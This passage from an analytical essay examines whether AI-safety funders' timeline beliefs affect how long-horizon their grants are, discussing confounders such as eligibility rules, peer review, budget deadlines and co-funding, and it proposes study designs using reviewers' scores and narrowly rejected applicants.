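The Alignment Project accepted a wider range of applicants but didn't offer them all the same kind of funding. According to UK AISI, universities and non-profits would typically receive grants, while companies might receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business. A company that had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three financial years might not be eligible. A mathematician at a start-up who wanted five years to prove a theorem might therefore have to convince an investor, while one at a university could apply for a grant.

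Universities are probably more likely than companies to propose slow work, because they train students and don't need a product to sell. Rules that favour universities therefore tend to make the effect of long timelines look larger than it is.

An invented example shows how much difference such rules can make. The Ash Fund and the Birch Fund each have $6 million and a median timeline of six years. Both score projects with the payoff-lag model, and both receive the same six applications, each for $2 million. Ash can fund only universities, and Birch can fund only companies and non-profits.

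| Project | Applicant | Years until useful | Value if in time | Score | Funded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of how models learn goals | University | 8 | 5.0 | 2.0 | Ash |
| New group of doctoral students | University | 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Ash |
| Proofs about debate | University | 5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | Ash |
| Service that attacks models to find flaws | Company | 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Birch |
| Tests for deception | Non-profit | 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | Birch |
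| Monitoring tool for AI agents | Company | 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Birch |

Ash's projects take 6.3 years on average to become useful, and Birch's take 1.3. Yet the two funds have identical beliefs and agree on the score of each project. If Birch's median timeline rose to 30 years, it would still fund the same three projects, because no eligible applicant has proposed a slower one.

### Who decides

NSF usually sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts. A programme officer considers their advice and makes a recommendation to a division director. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs the support of the staff member who investigated it and one other person.

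Suppose half of all experts think an unusual theory is brilliant and the other half think it is worthless. Two randomly chosen experts will both approve it 25% of the time, and a panel of six that needs at least five in favour will approve it 11% of the time. For a safer project that 90% of experts like, the figures are 81% and 89%. The pair is therefore about three times as likely to approve the safer project as the unusual theory, and the panel is about eight times as likely.

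NSF doesn't use a fixed vote like this, but a programme that relies on broad agreement will find it harder to fund divisive ideas. Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI mainly because of one enthusiastic reviewer. If slow theory is more divisive than quick experiments, peer review hides the effect of long timelines. But academic reviewers may value theory more than practical tools, which would exaggerate the effect. It isn't clear which tendency is stronger.

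### When the money has to be spent

The 2025 LessWrong post *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* reported that the Alignment Project wanted to distribute its first £15 million within six months. That deadline would have fallen shortly before the end of the government's financial year. A funder with so little time has reason to prefer teams that can start at once, even if it expects transformative AI to be decades away.

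The later years of the military's five-year awards are also not guaranteed, because payments depend on progress and future budgets. Researchers who can't count on the final years may plan to produce results earlier. In both cases, budget rules make public portfolios look more short-term, which hides the effect of timeline beliefs.

NSF avoided much of this problem by committing several years' money from a single budget, so the bias varies between public funders.

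### Shared applicants, money and advisers

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call also appeared on LessWrong, where users reposted the AI Forge announcement too. Many of the forum's readers think transformative AI will arrive soon. If they propose similar quick projects to every funder, all the portfolios will seem to favour quick projects and look more alike, whatever the funders believe.

This probably matters little for AI Forge, because each university can submit only one abstract. It could matter more for Schmidt Sciences, which accepts proposals from independent non-profits in any country.

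Co-funding also makes funders look more alike. Open Philanthropy contributed to NSF's programme, for example, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters for 2025, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. But Coefficient Giving's $28.7 million grant that year probably accounts for most of FAR.AI's total, so counting shared grantees would overstate how similar the two funders' choices were.

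People also carry ideas between funders, as Resolution's founders did when they left UK AISI for an organisation with EA funding. The UK government lists Buck Shlegeris among the Alignment Project's advisers, and his organisation, Redwood Research, is to receive a large grant from Coefficient Giving. Two other advisers, Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, have awards from Schmidt Sciences. Advisers don't necessarily choose the grants, but they can influence a funder's priorities. If they give similar advice to EA and non-EA funders, the funders' portfolios will differ less.

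### When one funder responds to another

DARPA wants AI Forge to complement the AI companies' research instead of duplicating it. This kind of gap-filling is a problem for any comparison that treats funders as independent.

Suppose Coefficient Giving and a public agency each spend $50 million on slow research. Coefficient Giving's timelines then shorten, and it moves $20 million from slow research to quick research. The agency's timelines stay the same, but it notices the gap in slow research and moves $10 million there from quick research. Coefficient Giving now spends $30 million on slow research and the agency spends $60 million.

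The change of belief reduced Coefficient Giving's spending on slow research by $20 million, and the two funders' combined spending by only $10 million. An outsider who compared the two funders would overestimate the effect at $30 million, a problem statisticians call interference.

More of these confounders seem to hide the effect of long timelines than exaggerate it, but we don't know how large each one is. The similar grant lengths of public and EA funders are therefore weak evidence that timeline beliefs don't affect how long grants last.

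### A cause that is hard to observe

NSF, DARPA, UK AISI and Schmidt Sciences don't say in their calls and research agendas when they expect transformative AI, so anyone comparing portfolios has to guess which funders have long timelines.

Wrong guesses make a real effect look smaller. Suppose funders with long timelines put 20 percentage points more of their money into slow research. If 40% of the supposedly long-horizon funders actually have short timelines, and 10% of the supposedly short-horizon funders have long ones, the difference between the groups will be

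20 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.1) = 10 points

This assumes the errors are unrelated to the funders' other characteristics. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, has short timelines, which suggests such errors could be common.

It may be unclear whose belief to measure. An NSF award can depend on a programme officer, a division director and up to ten reviewers, all with different timelines. Some may never have thought about the question. At ARIA, by contrast, the programme director's belief may matter more than everyone else's.

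A funder's documents can show that its staff know the evidence for short timelines without showing what they conclude from it. In its agenda, Schmidt Sciences cites a METR study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and asks how this length changes as models grow. The METR trend is a common argument for short timelines, but someone could cite it and still expect transformative AI in 2050.

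### The case for making the comparison anyway

A grantmaker can sometimes use another funder's awards without knowing the reasons for them. If Coefficient Giving's staff want to find slow research they have missed, they can start with the names and topics in the Alignment Project's awards. UK AISI may have supported Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli because of its timelines or because someone there liked physics. Either way, the award shows that two established physicists are willing to work on alignment, and it gives other funders a specific idea to assess.

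This is the strongest defence of the comparison, and it is enough for many practical purposes. But a project's absence from Coefficient Giving's list shows that the funders disagreed only if Coefficient Giving rejected it. Coefficient Giving may instead never have seen the project, or may have known that someone else was already funding it.

The comparison can also disprove sweeping claims without identifying a cause. For example, Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution disproves the claim that funders with short timelines never support theory, whatever Coefficient Giving's reasons were.

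Researchers can also follow one funder over time. Its legal powers and purpose usually stay much the same, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden change in its grants. ARIA's change of course is the best example. However, ARIA deliberately replaces its programme directors every few years to bring in new people and ideas, so a change of belief there may often coincide with a change of staff.

A before-and-after comparison of NSF's grant lengths can mislead because its main partner also changed, from Open Philanthropy to the military. In 2023 NSF offered AI safety grants of up to four years, while projects in AI Forge last one year. The shorter length could reflect a belief in shorter timelines, the change of partner, or both.

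*Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a government announcement published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a new agreement between NSF and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). It lists $40 million for AI Forge among several initiatives meant to get new technology to the armed forces faster. That aim explains the one-year limit at least as well as a change in NSF's timeline beliefs would.

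### Better research designs

Much of the information that researchers need already exists in funders' files. With the funders' cooperation, they could use it in several ways.

#### Estimating payoff lags without knowing the funder

Outsiders often have to guess from a project's title how soon it will be useful, and what they know about the funder can influence the guess. A better method would be to give experts anonymous summaries of the projects and ask them to estimate how long each will take to become useful.

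NSF required its applicants to use the headings "Components", "Rationale", "Safety Plan" and "Validation", so anyone familiar with the programme would recognise their proposals even with the funder's name removed. Someone else would first need to rewrite every proposal in a standard format.

At least two experts should assess each summary, once assuming that AI will speed up the research and once assuming that it won't. If the experts disagree by more than the funders' portfolios differ, nobody can say with much confidence which portfolio is slower. Even if they agree, this method only improves the measurement of portfolios and doesn't remove any of the confounders.

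#### Following applicants who narrowly missed

UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60 of them. Researchers could ask the other 41 teams whether they found money elsewhere, from whom, and whether they still did the work. If EA funders supported the quick projects but not the slow ones, that would be much better evidence about their time horizons than the absence of slow projects from a list of awards. The answers would also show how often one funder supports projects that another turned down.

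There are few teams to compare, though. A study of whether funded teams were more likely than rejected ones to be working on alignment three years later would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points. The difference would have to be larger for the same chance of detection if the study included only the teams closest to the cut-off, which make the fairest comparison.

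The military's five-year awards attract more applicants. The latest competition had 451 initial proposals, 74 full ones and 20 winners. Few of the projects are likely to concern AI safety, but researchers could use the competition to study what happens to slow research when it narrowly misses funding.

#### Asking reviewers about their timelines

A funder could ask its reviewers when they expect transformative AI, allowing "no view" as an answer. Researchers could then compare how reviewers with different timelines scored the same proposals. All the reviewers would work under the same mandate, budget and eligibility rules, so most of the differences between funders would not affect the comparison.

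For the earlier example of a quick project and a slow one, the payoff-lag model predicts that someone with a 15-year median would value the slow project 2.9 times as highly as the quick one, while someone with a 3-year median would value it only 0.8 times as highly. A difference that large could show up even in fairly noisy scores.

Reviewers with short timelines may differ in other ways, such as knowing more about language models. To deal with this, the funder could give a randomly chosen half of its reviewers a persuasive forecast before they start. It would be hard to find a forecast that changes only their timelines, because news of rapid AI progress may also convince them that AI will speed up slow research.

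#### Comparing decisions on the same proposal

If several funders scored the same proposals, their scores could be compared without any difference in who applies to each funder. The Alignment Project may already have such scores, because UK AISI's *How to apply* says that each funder in the coalition could assess applications by its own criteria.

Suppose one funder gives a slow project 7 out of 10 and a quick one 6, while another gives them 5 and 8. The first funder prefers the slow project by one point, and the second prefers the quick one by three. This four-point gap would stay the same if one funder were more generous and raised both its scores by the same amount.

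The funders' criteria could still explain the gap, so researchers would also need to know what the people scoring the proposals believed about timelines. The simplest way to find out would be to ask them on the scoring form. Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and Google DeepMind could try this in their joint call on groups of AI agents.
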